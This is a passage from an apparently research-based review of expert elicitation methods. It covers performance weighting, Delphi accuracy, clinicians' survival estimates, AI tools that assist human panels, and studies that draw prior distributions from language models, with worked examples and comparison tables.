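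Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose that one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining record favours the first expert, who now gets four times as much weight as the second. The combined forecast for heads rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, which leaves only 32% for the missing tail. Removing a head instead lowers the forecast for heads to 32%, so the combination always gives the missing toss a lower probability than the 50% it would have given with the full record. Leaving out a fifth of the questions probably has a milder form of the same bias.

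Cooke also reported in 2016 that many of Lin and Cheng's figures did not match the published ones. In 6 of the 28 studies, he could not work out which data they had used. Their combined score for the performance-weighted panel in a study of space debris was 0.000006, while the published score was 0.25. He added that outdated software had affected some of the published scores. Much of the case for performance weights comes from Cooke and his co-authors, but the data are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

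Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, make the more basic argument that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because it is difficult to construct a reliable and valid measure of expertise in a subject. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, pointed to extensive public data on expert performance that their evaluation had not used. Bolger and Rowe were not persuaded. In their response, subtitled *There is Data, and then there is Data*, they insisted that only experimental evidence would settle the matter.

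Experts may also do well on a dozen questions by luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers 1,000 times, randomly reassigning the answers to each question among imaginary experts. If only luck separated the real experts, a panel's average calibration score should have landed in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. They estimate that luck could explain the differences between experts in about one panel in five.

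Experts may differ more consistently in how well they judge their own uncertainty than in how much they know. In Cooke's 2025 analysis, differences between experts explained only 8% of the variation in where the true answer fell within the stated distribution, while differences between questions explained 40%. But the expert mattered more than the question in whether a 90% range contained the answer. Both sides may therefore be partly right. Seed questions may be poor at identifying who knows the subject best, but they do seem to identify people who give sensible ranges, at least on similar questions.

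It is much harder to establish whether this skill carries over to the question of interest. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that analysts rarely get to observe the quantity of interest, so tests of the weights also rely on seed questions. Hanea and Nane note that researchers do not yet know how well experts can extrapolate to neighbouring fields. They also cite two studies in which experts who did well at giving quantiles tended to do worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

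### Checks against later survival data

In drug appraisals, researchers can sometimes check experts' estimates against observed outcomes. *Why TSD26 Matters* compares clinicians' survival estimates for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer with later trial results. *Bridging the Gap* (Gahan, Law and colleagues, 2026), another Costello Medical review, does the same for blood cancers.

| | Four common cancers | Blood cancers |
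|---|---|---|
| Appraisals that used expert opinion | 44 | 35 |
| Appraisals with both usable estimates and later data | 9 | 8 |
| Time points compared | 26 | 89 |
| Estimates within 5 percentage points | 13 (50%) | 66 (74%) |
| Estimates too low | 12 | 13 |
| Estimates too high | 1 | 10 |

The larger errors went in both directions for blood cancers, but 12 of the 13 for the four common cancers were too pessimistic. The clinicians may have been cautious, or later treatment may have improved. Companies may also be more likely to publish long-term results when patients live longer than expected.

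The percentages are less reliable than they look. Several time points come from the same trial, so the 89 comparisons are not independent. A margin of 5 points is also generous when few patients survive. An estimate of 10% survival counts as accurate even if the true figure is 6%. Neither review reports whether the clinicians' ranges were wide enough, or how well a statistical model would have done without the clinicians' input.

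The reviews also mostly assess informal opinion. Of the 32 blood-cancer appraisals that described their method, only four followed a structured approach. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* (Forsyth, Uttley and Wong, 2025) found four NICE cancer appraisals that used structured elicitation for survival between October 2023 and October 2024. Gahan and colleagues saw no clear difference in accuracy between approaches, but with only eight usable appraisals they were unlikely to detect one. It is still unclear whether the SHELF sessions that the NICE Decision Support Unit describes produce better survival estimates than an ordinary advisory board.

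### Does Delphi improve accuracy or only agreement?

A Delphi panel can reach agreement without getting closer to the truth. Suppose five people estimate a quantity at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the true value is 60. They see that the group average is 30, and each moves halfway towards it, to 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. The spread has halved, but the average is still 30. The group's average improves only if the people furthest from the truth move more than the others, for instance because somebody has given them a good reason.

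Controlled studies suggest that Delphi groups often do improve. In 2001 Rowe, who co-wrote the critique of Cooke's weights, and George Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi groups with "statistical groups", in which members never see each other's answers and the experimenter averages their estimates. The Delphi groups did better in 12 of 14 studies, according to *Improving deliberation*.

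Those experiments may not tell us much about panels of specialists. RAND's 1968 tests used university students. Laboratory studies commonly ask for a single number and leave out the written reasons, which are probably the most useful part of the feedback. Single numbers also provide no evidence about calibration, so Delphi's 12 wins out of 14 are a reason to expect more accurate best guesses, but not necessarily better distributions.

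Agreement was also an unreliable sign of accuracy among Cooke's experts, who were not using Delphi. In panels that were well calibrated overall, experts whose ranges caught and missed the same answers as their colleagues' tended to be better calibrated than the others, but in badly calibrated panels they tended to be worse. Someone cannot tell from agreement alone which kind of panel it is.

### Rare events and distant horizons

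There is no comparable record for the questions on which decision-makers may need experts most, because seed questions cannot cover disasters that have never happened or the state of the ice sheets in 2100. The glaciologists' 16 seed questions could reveal overconfidence about ice that scientists had already measured, but they could not test anyone's understanding of ice in a world 5 °C warmer.

Even a large set of seed questions would be too small to test experts' probabilities for rare events. Suppose all 580 seed questions had been about separate events, and the experts had given each one a probability of 1 in 1,000. If they were right, the expected number of events would be 0.6. If the true probability were five times as high, there would still be a 5% chance that none happened. A panel's good record with 5% and 95% quantiles is therefore weak evidence that it can judge 1-in-1,000 risks.

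Experts also have trouble expressing very small percentages. Hanea and Nane describe experts who give 0% as their 5% quantile, which implies a 5% chance that the true percentage is zero or less. If advising them to think in relative frequencies does not help, the analyst usually adds a tiny amount, such as 10⁻⁸, to make the calculation work. It is then unclear what the expert believes about the low end of the range.

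Long-range forecasts are also untested. Cooke's 49 studies date from 2006 to 2019, so their seed questions can't have tested forecasts more than about 14 years ahead, and many of those questions were about existing data. Survival forecasts have been checked only for as long as the trials have followed their patients. Judgments about latent quantities can never be checked against an answer, and two human panels have disagreed on the same questions about cyberattacks.

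## How can AI help human experts state their judgments?

An AI system can help a human panel without supplying any of its estimates. In a SHELF session or a Delphi study, somebody has to find the experts, write the dossier, word the questions, fit the curves, look for contradictions and summarise the discussion. Language models can do parts of all these tasks while the experts still decide the final distribution. So far, researchers have mostly tested whether the models can do the work, and hardly ever whether using them makes the experts' estimates more accurate.

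### Finding experts and preparing the evidence

A language model can search publications and online profiles for people who know a subject. This may give the organisers a longer list than their own contacts would, but the list will favour people who publish, and a good engineer or clinician may publish little. The list also won't show who is good at judging uncertainty, and most of the experts in Cooke's studies were not good at it. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), which reports on a Delphi-style panel of human experts and an AI system, concludes that the method depends heavily on whom the organisers select.

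Preparing the dossier is a more promising task. Ishak and Caro, in *AI-Assisted Time-to-Event Projection*, asked a language model how long patients with stage B or C colon cancer could expect to live without newer treatments. The model found the relevant trial, summarised the patients' risk profile and estimated 5 to 7 years, with its reasoning. When given several survival curves to choose from, it considered both statistical fit and plausibility, but it did not reject curves with implausible tails until Ishak and Caro asked about them. The tail covers the years after the trial ended, which clinicians are there to judge.

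The summary of the trial belongs in a dossier, but the estimate of 5 to 7 years does not, because experts who read it first may anchor on it. *Distribird* (2026) searches the scientific literature, weights each source by relevance, and fits a distribution, which experts may also anchor on. It reports a confidence level, flags questions outside its scope, and records where each number came from so that experts can check it. Organisers could share the list of weighted sources and withhold the fitted distribution until everyone has made a first judgment.

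Experts can catch a wrong figure in an AI-written dossier by looking it up, but they may not notice that a study is missing. The simplest safeguard is probably to send them the draft and ask what it leaves out.

Language models can also test the wording of a question before a human panel sees it. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels, the briefing on ransomware gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an amount of $550,000 for those who do. The question was only about the amount paid by victims who pay, but four of the five simulated experts started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. The same thing happened with a second language model, and clearer wording removed the problem. Such a pretest costs little, although it may also flag ambiguities that would not confuse a human expert.

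### Asking the questions

Software can already take an expert through the usual questions about quantiles. *elicito* (2025), for example, fits priors to an expert's answers and has a person confirm that the result matches what the expert expects. Language models let experts answer in ordinary sentences instead.

*LLM-Prior* (2025) used a language model to turn statements about a coin into beta distributions. For someone who was "quite confident" that heads and tails were equally likely, the model chose Beta(5, 5). That distribution is equivalent to ten imaginary tosses, and its 90% interval for the chance of heads runs from 25% to 75%. Most people who are that confident would probably give a much narrower range. The same words can fit many distributions, so the program has to show the expert the interval and ask whether it looks right, as a SHELF facilitator would.

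A single sentence from an expert can make a language model's prior more useful. *HapBO* (2026) uses a language model to write a prior for a system that chooses which experiment to run next. On one specialised laboratory problem, the model's own prior brought no improvement. After a human expert added one informative sentence, the system needed fewer than half as many experiments to reach about the same result.

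Pitcan's method automates more of the facilitator's work. Quantiles become hard to explain when a question involves several unknown quantities at once, so Pitcan asks for example values instead of summary statistics:

1. The expert names some possible values, x₁, x₂ and so on.
2. The expert rates how plausible each one is, on any scale. Call the ratings z₁, z₂ and so on.
3. The program chooses a family of curves, where p(x; θ) is the height of the curve at x for parameters θ.
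4. The program finds the parameters θ and the scale factor c that minimise Σ (c × p(xᵢ; θ) − zᵢ)².

Pitcan fits a curve by minimising the squared differences between its height and the expert's ratings. SHELF's software also minimises squared differences, but between cumulative probabilities. Pitcan envisages a tool that updates the curve after each example and shows it to the expert for feedback.

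Suppose a clinician gives 5%, 10% and 15% as possible ten-year survival figures and rates their plausibility at 2, 10 and 4. The best-fitting normal curve has a mean of 10.7% and a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points, so its 90% interval runs from about 5.5% to 15.9%. Three examples are just enough to determine the curve's mean, standard deviation and scale. With more examples, the curve usually cannot match every rating, so the program looks for the closest fit.

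Pitcan tested the method on simulated experts, whose true distributions he knew, and added random errors to their ratings. With errors of about 20%, eight examples were enough to place the centre of a normal curve within a quarter of a standard deviation in 96% of runs. Finding the shape of a beta curve with similar reliability took about 40 examples, which is a lot to ask of a busy specialist. Spacing the examples evenly up to two standard deviations on either side of the centre cut the squared error for the normal curve by about a third, but going out to three brought no gain.

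When the ratings' errors exceed roughly 60%, the program does better to ignore them and fit the curve to the examples alone. To see how accurate people are, Pitcan used eleven data sets in which participants had estimated how many people die each year from up to 41 causes. The estimates varied too little. When one cause was 100 times as common as another, participants typically estimated it to be only about nine times as common. Even after Pitcan allowed for this, the remaining errors ranged from 79% to 197%, above the 60% threshold in every data set.

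Pitcan regards these figures as an upper limit, because recalling death statistics is harder than saying which of two values seems more plausible. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured the errors experts make when rating their own examples. He also simulated experts with errors as large as those in the death estimates. The estimated centre of a normal curve remained unbiased and became more precise with more examples. For the shape of a beta curve, the success rate levelled off at about one in three. The method may therefore find the middle of an expert's beliefs but miss the probability of extreme values, which risk analysts often need.

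### Questions that the AI did not think to ask

A facilitator also has to decide what to ask about. Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, model an expert's reasoning as a tree of yes-or-no questions. In their main example, a research team decides whether to apply for a grant. Kovalerchuk and Fegley asked Perplexity AI, a search service that uses several language models, to draft the questions, and it produced 20 sensible ones on matters such as eligibility, budget, deadlines and risks.

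A human-made tree that Kovalerchuk and Fegley present for the same decision has 13 detailed questions. Seven are about the team's history with the sponsor and with the official who would oversee the project, such as whether the team would work with them again. None of the AI's 20 questions covers this, though the human tree leaves out deadlines and risks. This is one example with one AI service, and Kovalerchuk and Fegley call their case studies proofs of concept. A newer model or a better prompt might have produced the missing questions. But only someone who knew that past relations matter could notice the gap, which is a good reason to let experts add questions before the session.

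The AI did worse when it had to combine the answers. It grouped its 20 questions under seven broader ones and proposed that the team should apply if at least six of the seven answers were yes. Kovalerchuk and Fegley also give a worked example in which an expert judges four combinations of answers to the same seven questions. The AI's rule gives a different verdict on three of them:

| What is missing from the project | Yes answers out of 7 | Expert's verdict | AI's rule |
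|---|---|---|---|
| Partners, compliance, impact | 4 | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| Organisational readiness, finances | 5 | Apply | Do not apply |
| Fit with the funding call | 6 | Do not apply | Apply |
| Feasibility, partners, impact | 4 | Apply | Do not apply |

This expert considers fit with the call essential, and a rule that only counts yes answers cannot capture that. Kovalerchuk and Fegley therefore ask the expert about whole combinations of answers, and they need fewer questions because they assume that improving one answer never makes the decision worse. If the expert would not apply when only the fit is missing, they would not apply in any case where the fit is missing. That answer alone settles 64 of the 128 possible combinations, and the four answers together settle 83. The method produces a yes-or-no rule, not a probability distribution, so in a risk elicitation it would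 mainly help to work out which factors the experts should consider.

### Checking the answers and summarising the discussion

The assumption that reduces the number of questions can also expose contradictions. If an expert would apply in one case but not in another that is better in every respect, either the expert has made a mistake or the assumption is wrong. But a program can find such contradictions only by asking some questions whose answers it could have inferred, so a thorough check uses up some of the time the method saves.

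Simple software can do many checks without a language model, such as spotting a median outside an expert's own range or flagging the large disagreements that a SHELF facilitator looks for. A language model is useful for comparing an expert's numbers with their written reasons. If an expert writes that the evidence is very weak and gives a narrow range, the program can prompt them to explain the mismatch, but it should not suggest a new number.

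Summaries of the discussion can help in the same way, and Lorenz and Fritz have tried this with simulated experts. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) used a language model to facilitate discussions among real people. After the first of its two studies, the system drew up 53 rules from transcripts, surveys and outcomes, and the facilitator used them in the second. Participants' average rating of how productive the facilitator was fell from 3.96 to 3.66, although the second group had also been slightly less favourable to AI beforehand. These ratings measure satisfaction, and experts may dislike a facilitator who makes them reconsider their ranges.

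### A comparison answer from a model

A language model can also answer the panel's question, so the experts can compare their own judgments with its answer. John Paul Gosling, a statistician who has written about SHELF, calls such a model a "straw man" expert, and in the summer of 2025 he tested how well language models could serve as one.

Gosling gave ten models the questions that a SHELF facilitator would ask a human expert. The models were GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Copilot, DeepSeek V3, Gemini Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Mistral's Le Chat and Qwen3. One quantity they estimated was the length of the largest living giant squid, for which SHELF has an example dossier. The other was the percentage by which UK deaths would fall if fine-particle air pollution dropped to the World Health Organization's guideline level. He told the models to use only the dossier and not what they had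 learned in training. Each model estimated each quantity five times, for 100 runs in all.

Every model gave coherent first answers and reasonable justifications. The models' final medians for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 metres, a spread that Gosling thought human experts might also show. When the protocol required the models to check their answers, about half of them sometimes revised their numbers in a way that contradicted their own reasoning, like an expert who decides that a range is too narrow and then narrows it further. One model did so consistently. On the air-pollution question, most models changed the distance between their quartiles, usually by no more than 3 percentage points.

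The test shows that a model can follow most of a SHELF protocol, but not that its estimates are accurate, because Gosling did not compare them with a true value or a human panel. The instruction to ignore training data is hard to enforce, particularly for a published example like the squid. The models were from 2025, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes when they revise.

Length was another problem. Most models wrote about 4,000 words in total, which takes about 17 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. One regularly wrote more than 20,000, which takes over 83 minutes. In the workshop described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts had 7.5 minutes per question to read the material and give a first estimate, 5 minutes for discussion and 2.5 minutes to revise.

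Gosling lists four risks. Experts may see the AI as a gimmick or feel that it is there to replace them. They may anchor on its numbers. The other two risks are confidentiality and changes to the model version during a project. He suggests that experts might give their own answers before seeing the AI's, to reduce anchoring.

That protects the first judgment, but the AI's answer can still strongly influence the second. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, both independently and with an AI recommendation. Across 560 assessments, their final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's independent figure and 0.44 to the AI's. An expert who first said 20% and then saw the AI say 40% would settle on about 29%. Under time pressure the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. Moving towards the AI is sensible if the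 AI is accurate, which researchers can check in pathology but not for a quantity without data. If the AI counted as one member of a six-person panel, its weight should be only about 0.17.

How much people defer to AI also varies from person to person. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants could use an AI's recommendation when estimating the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. Participants who were 50 points more confident (out of 100) in their own first estimate gave the AI about 14 percentage points less weight, and those who rated the AI's accuracy 50 points higher gave it about 17 points more. In a panel, overconfident experts might therefore keep their numbers while more cautious ones move towards the AI.

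Organisers could reduce the pull of an AI's estimate by not showing experts a single number. The prompts in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) make a model propose at least two sets of priors and discuss the strengths and weaknesses of each, which gives experts arguments to examine. Showing the AI's answers during training instead of during the elicitation might also help. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants judged the probability that a white blood cell was a blast cell, and in one phase they saw an AI's prediction after each judgment instead of the correct answer. As the title indicates, people's calibration can improve even when the AI is poorly calibrated. It is an open question whether this carries over to specialists judging unfamiliar risks.

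### Has anyone compared AI-run with human-run elicitation?

Few experts have used such tools on real risks. At a reliability engineering symposium in 2025, Papakonstantinou and colleagues presented PrivateAIDelphi, a Delphi-style method for assessing safety-critical systems. "Private AI" usually means a model that an organisation runs under its own control. *On-Premise AI Solutions for Nordic Nuclear Applications* (Sütfeld and Thore, 2025) reports that nuclear operators in Sweden and Finland said servers must stay on company premises. Lorenz and Fritz describe PrivateAIDelphi as AI-assisted identification of nuclear reactor risks. Identifying risks comes before estimating their probabilities and is easier to check, because engineers can look through a list for errors and gaps. There seems to be no published follow-up in which reactor specialists used the tool to give probabilities.

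*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* reports the closest later trial. The AI gave structured reasons, but the human experts had to supply those based on experience, practical constraints or ethics, and the facilitator needed broad and deep expertise. The trial had few expert raters and aimed for consensus rather than accurate estimates.

No published study appears to have compared the accuracy of AI-run and human-run elicitation, but two have compared AI and human interviewers on other measures. *AI Conversational Interviewing* randomly assigned university students to an AI or a human interviewer for the same questionnaire on political topics, and compared how well the interviewers followed the guidelines and how good the answers were. *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*, by van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach, used ChatGPT to extract experts' knowledge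 about the game Dungeons & Dragons. It paired AI or human interviews with AI or human write-ups and scored the resulting structured descriptions of the game against a reference version. This comes closer to measuring accuracy, but the study did not score probabilities.

Researchers could test AI facilitation directly by randomly assigning experts to a human or an AI facilitator, giving everyone the same dossier and seed questions, and comparing the calibration and information scores. Checking whether the two groups agree would not be enough, because groups of human experts also disagree with each other, as Jackson and colleagues note about AI risk. The test would also need many experts, because calibration varies so much between experts that a small trial would hide any difference between the facilitators.

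## How is a prior drawn from a language model, and how much is it worth?

The simplest way to get a probability distribution from a language model is to ask for one. Because a model's description of its own uncertainty may be unreliable, researchers have also developed less direct methods, such as reading the probabilities the model computes while it writes a number. They have tested most of these methods on quantities whose true values they knew, which allows a rough estimate of how many real observations a model's prior can replace.

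### Asking for a distribution

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) elicits priors in two ways. The model either chooses a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and gives its parameters, or it gives the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles, much as a human expert would. Giving parameters leaves more room for mistakes. A lognormal distribution suits positive quantities with a few very large values, such as the money companies raise, but its parameters are on a logarithmic scale. If the intended typical value is $30 and the model writes 30 as the first parameter, the stated median is about $10 trillion. The prompt warns against this mistake and tells the model to convert its answer back as a check.

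The spread of a prior is also easy to misunderstand. The weights of individual American adults with diabetes vary a lot, but a prior for their average weight should express only uncertainty about that average. Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, found a similar problem when they asked GPT-4o for a best guess at the correlation between two variables and a standard deviation around it. The standard deviation was 0.1 in 74% of 2,096 cases. They concluded that the model was giving the sampling error of a study with 100 participants (1/√100 = 0.1), whatever the variables were. A standard deviation that hardly changes between pairs of variables cannot reflect how much the model knows about each pair.

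Renda and colleagues also tried both question formats, several system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a question) and different amounts of reasoning with two models. None of these changes meaningfully affected the quality of the priors.

### Telling the model to be an expert

Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, tried to imitate a human elicitation more closely. For each task they had the model write a description of a suitable expert, then told it to adopt that role and return a distribution in a fixed format. Without such firm instructions, models tended to recommend consulting a real expert. They compared the models' answers with distributions that six psychology researchers had given in an earlier study for typical effect sizes and correlations in their specialties. The models answered as an expert, as a non-expert or as a simulated conference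 of experts, with and without a mention of SHELF.

Asking the models to pose as specialists in different branches of psychology had no noticeable effect on their distributions. Asking for an expert, a conference or SHELF made some models more cautious, giving extreme values more probability. The choice of model mattered more. Most models centred the typical effect on 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, while GPT-4 centred it on about 0.5. For correlations, the models' distributions looked little like the psychologists'. GPT-4 gave a single symmetrical hump, and the others concentrated probability at both ends of the range.

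These models date from 2023 and earlier, and newer ones might imitate psychologists better. But the result is not very surprising, because asking a single model once involves none of SHELF's steps, even if the prompt names the method.

### AutoElicit: one question in a hundred wordings

The answer to a single prompt may depend on accidents of wording. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, therefore ask the same question in 100 wordings. Their method supplies priors for linear models, which predict an outcome by multiplying each feature of a case, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, by a weight and adding up the results. Doctors like these models because they can see what each feature contributes. The unknown quantities are the weights. The method works as follows:

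1. A person writes a description of the task in two parts, one for the role that the model should play and one for the question.
2. A language model rephrases each part ten times. Every combination of a role and a question gives one description, so there are 100.
3. For each description, the model gives a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ for the weight of each feature.
4. The program combines the 100 normal curves for a weight θ into a mixture, p(θ) = Σ πₖ N(θ; μₖ, σₖ²), in which the shares πₖ are random and add up to 1.
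5. The program updates this prior with the available data by Bayes' rule.

If the wording changes the answers a lot, the mixture becomes wide or has several humps, which a single normal curve could not show.

Capstick and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 on one artificial and five medical data sets. The most convincing test was detecting urinary tract infections in people with dementia, using the team's own data from home sensors that tracked movement and sleep. These data were private, so the models could not have seen them in training. Each label required a urine sample and a health professional, so the team had only 371 labelled days from 78 people. With the elicited prior, about 15 labels gave the same accuracy that a standard normal prior, centred on zero, reached 220 days later in the study.

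Experts can add their knowledge to such a prior in ordinary sentences. When the researchers added that people with an infection wake more at night and use the bathroom more, and that earlier infections raise the risk, the weights on those three features rose, as they should. Accuracy improved only slightly, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had already given all three positive weights.

The priors were not always informative. For heart disease, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly returned standard normal distributions, so its prior did no better than the default. Capstick and colleagues find this reassuring, since the model gave a vague prior when it had little information to add. The other two models gave considerably better priors here.

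The researchers also compared AutoElicit with in-context learning, in which the user puts the task and some solved examples into the prompt and the model predicts new cases itself. To find the prior behind these predictions, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for predictions on random inputs before it had seen any examples, and fitted a linear model to its answers. The fitted weights often centred on zero, unlike the priors GPT-3.5 Turbo had stated when asked directly. The researchers suspect that the language model has the knowledge but does not use it when predicting. The same model can therefore yield different priors depending on the elicitation method, and it isn't obvious that any of them is the model's real belief.

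### Priors that the model does not state

Gong and Castro Fernandez ask the model only for the correlation, as a number between −1 and 1, and not for a standard deviation. They then look at the probabilities the model gave to other possible digits. Suppose that after "0." the model gives the digit 6 a probability of 70%, and that after the 6 it gives 5 a probability of 40%. The probability of the answer 0.65 is then 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%. The program does this for every combination of likely fragments that makes a valid number, adds the probabilities of duplicates such as 0.65 and .65, and rescales all the probabilities to total 100%.

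This gives a set of separate points, so the program replaces each point with a small normal curve and adds the curves up. The width of the curves matters a great deal, and Gong and Castro Fernandez chose the one that best fitted 300 other correlations whose true values they knew. It was 0.4, four times the standard deviation GPT-4o usually gave. With that width, the prior had the right sign for 79% of the 2,096 pairs and was off by 0.26 on average. Its 95% intervals contained the true correlation 89% of the time, compared with 49% for the distributions the model gave directly.

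Most of the improvement in coverage seems to come from the 300 known answers. When the program set the interval width by a standard formula instead, the signs were right just as often, but the intervals contained the truth only 60% of the time. The researchers add that an analyst must choose the width again for a different model, prompt or kind of quantity.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, use a technique psychologists developed for people. To find GPT-4's prior for how long men live, a program tells the model a man's current age and asks it to predict his lifespan. If the answer is 80, the program picks a new age at random between 1 and 80, as if it had met the man at a random moment of his life, and asks again. After 12 rounds it keeps the last answer. It repeats this process 100 times, and the 100 final answers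 form the prior distribution.

The method assumes that the model answers like a Bayesian. Let h be the lifespan and d the current age. Under this assumption, the model draws h from the posterior, which is proportional to p(d | h) × p(h), where p(h) is its prior. The program then draws a new d from p(d | h). Alternating the two draws is Gibbs sampling, and after enough rounds the values of h follow p(h) whatever the starting age.

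For everyday quantities such as film lengths and cake baking times, the peaks of GPT-4's distributions matched those that psychologists had found in people. GPT-4's answers were more realistic than people's for the reigns of pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate. Zhu and Griffiths then tried events whose dates nobody knows. The program gave GPT-4 a supposed year for the arrival of human-level AI and asked when superhuman AI would follow, and so on. The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

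There are two reasons to be careful with these dates. First, they depend on the model updating its predictions by Bayes' rule. Capstick and colleagues tested this for GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that it roughly held on a diabetes data set but not on a heart disease one. Second, the researchers had to decide how the program would pick the year of the first event, and they made every year between 2024 and the model's last answer equally likely. A different choice could have produced a different median. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that such priors resemble what people already believe, so the priors are probably better as a summary of opinion than as an independent forecast.

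A third approach uses the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a text. A probe is a small program trained to predict something from these activations. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers and had it guess the next value 100 times for each. They then trained probes to predict the mean, median and quantiles of the 100 guesses from the activations alone, before the model had written a digit. The probes got the order of magnitude right more than 90% of the time and closely tracked the spread of the guesses. Probes could therefore save a lot of repeated questioning. However, they learned to predict the model's guesses and not the true next value, so even a perfect probe would reproduce any overconfidence in the guesses.

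### Counting a prior's worth in observations

The two ways of measuring how many observations a prior is worth can give very different answers. The first uses the prior alone, so a Beta(a, b) prior is worth a + b imaginary trials, as in the earlier example of the safety device. The second compares the prior with reality and is the number of real observations that would give an equally accurate estimate.

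Suppose a model gives Beta(300, 700) as its prior for the share of patients who get a side effect, and the true share is 40%. The prior's mean is 30%, so it is off by 10 percentage points. Its parameters sum to 1,000, so it has the weight of 1,000 patients in an update. But it is only about as accurate as a sample of 24 patients, which has a typical error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 24), or 10 points. If 40 of 100 real patients then have the side effect, the posterior mean is 340/1,100, or 31%, barely higher than the prior's 30%.

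Selby and colleagues used both counts. For 25 questions about proportions in fields such as health care and marketing, a + b depended strongly on the language model. Llama models gave low values, GPT models higher ones, and Mistral 7B sometimes gave values above 1,000. These values measure only how confident each answer was. For the second count, the researchers asked the models for December temperatures and rainfall in 25 cities and compared the answers with weather records. In many cases the prior was worth almost nothing, because a simple statistical model beat it after seeing two days of records, the fewest from which one can calculate a standard deviation.

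### OpenEstimate

Weather in large cities is easy to look up, and a model may remember it. Renda and colleagues wanted questions whose answers could be calculated from data but that nobody had written down. They took three large data sets: job adverts from Glassdoor, company finances from PitchBook and the American health survey NHANES. A program picked random subgroups, defined by up to three conditions, and calculated an average for each, such as the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. The program kept a subgroup only if its average differed enough from the overall figure, so that a model couldn't do well by ignoring the conditions. This produced 178 statistics, a few of which cover a whole data set.

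The program compared each prior with an estimate from a small random sample of the same subgroup. For a question about diabetic adults, for instance, it drew the records of five of them and combined these with a flat prior. Across the models, the priors were about as accurate as estimates from five records. The table shows how often the priors from OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than a sample did, and how often adding the prior to a sample improved the estimate.

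| | Job adverts | Company finances | Health survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of statistics | 43 | 61 | 74 |
| Prior closer than 5 records | 37.0% | 50.8% | 74.3% |
| Prior closer than 30 records | 8.7% | 50.8% | 37.8% |
| Prior plus 5 records better than 5 records | 71.4% | 69.6% | 70.4% |
| Prior plus 30 records better than 30 records | 70.5% | 81.6% | 50.4% |

The prior was worth five records on average, but this varied widely between fields. For health, it usually beat five people's records but didn't help once 30 were available. For job adverts, it usually lost to five adverts but still improved the estimate when combined with them. For company finances, the prior won equally often at every sample size, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums, so even 30 companies picked at random estimate the average poorly.

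A win rate also ignores the size of the errors. Most models had an average error no lower than that of five records, and some had a much higher one. Renda and colleagues also scored the whole distribution, with a measure that penalises both distance from the truth and unnecessary width. o4-mini's penalty was 2.4 times that of five records for job adverts, 1.2 times for health and about equal for finance. Five job adverts or five patient records are usually easy to obtain, so a prior of this quality matters mainly when even those are unavailable.

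The models were Llama 3.1 in two sizes, GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B. The smaller Llama got the units so wrong that the researchers left it out of most comparisons. The others, except the larger Llama, were about equally accurate. The newest came out in spring 2025, and today's models are far more capable, so their priors may be worth more than five records.

### Does such a prior improve a small study?

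An analyst with 20 observations would rarely use a flat prior, because statisticians have good general-purpose methods for small samples. A language model's prior is worth the trouble only if it beats those methods. Zou and Liu (2026) ran this stricter test in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, published in November, using two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

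They studied regressions, in which several features jointly predict an outcome, such as the price of a house from its size, age and location. Each feature has a coefficient, like the weights in AutoElicit. They gave the language model a description of the data, but not the data itself, and it returned a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient. They compared these priors with classical priors centred on zero, which assume that most features matter little. Several of the classical priors use the data to set the strength of the pull towards zero.

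The table gives the typical prediction error on new cases after 20 observations, with the outcome in standard units. The percentages compare the language model's prior with the best classical prior.

| Data set | Standard normal prior | Best classical prior | Language model's prior | Change against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California housing, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
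| Diabetes | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California housing, real | 2.193 | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

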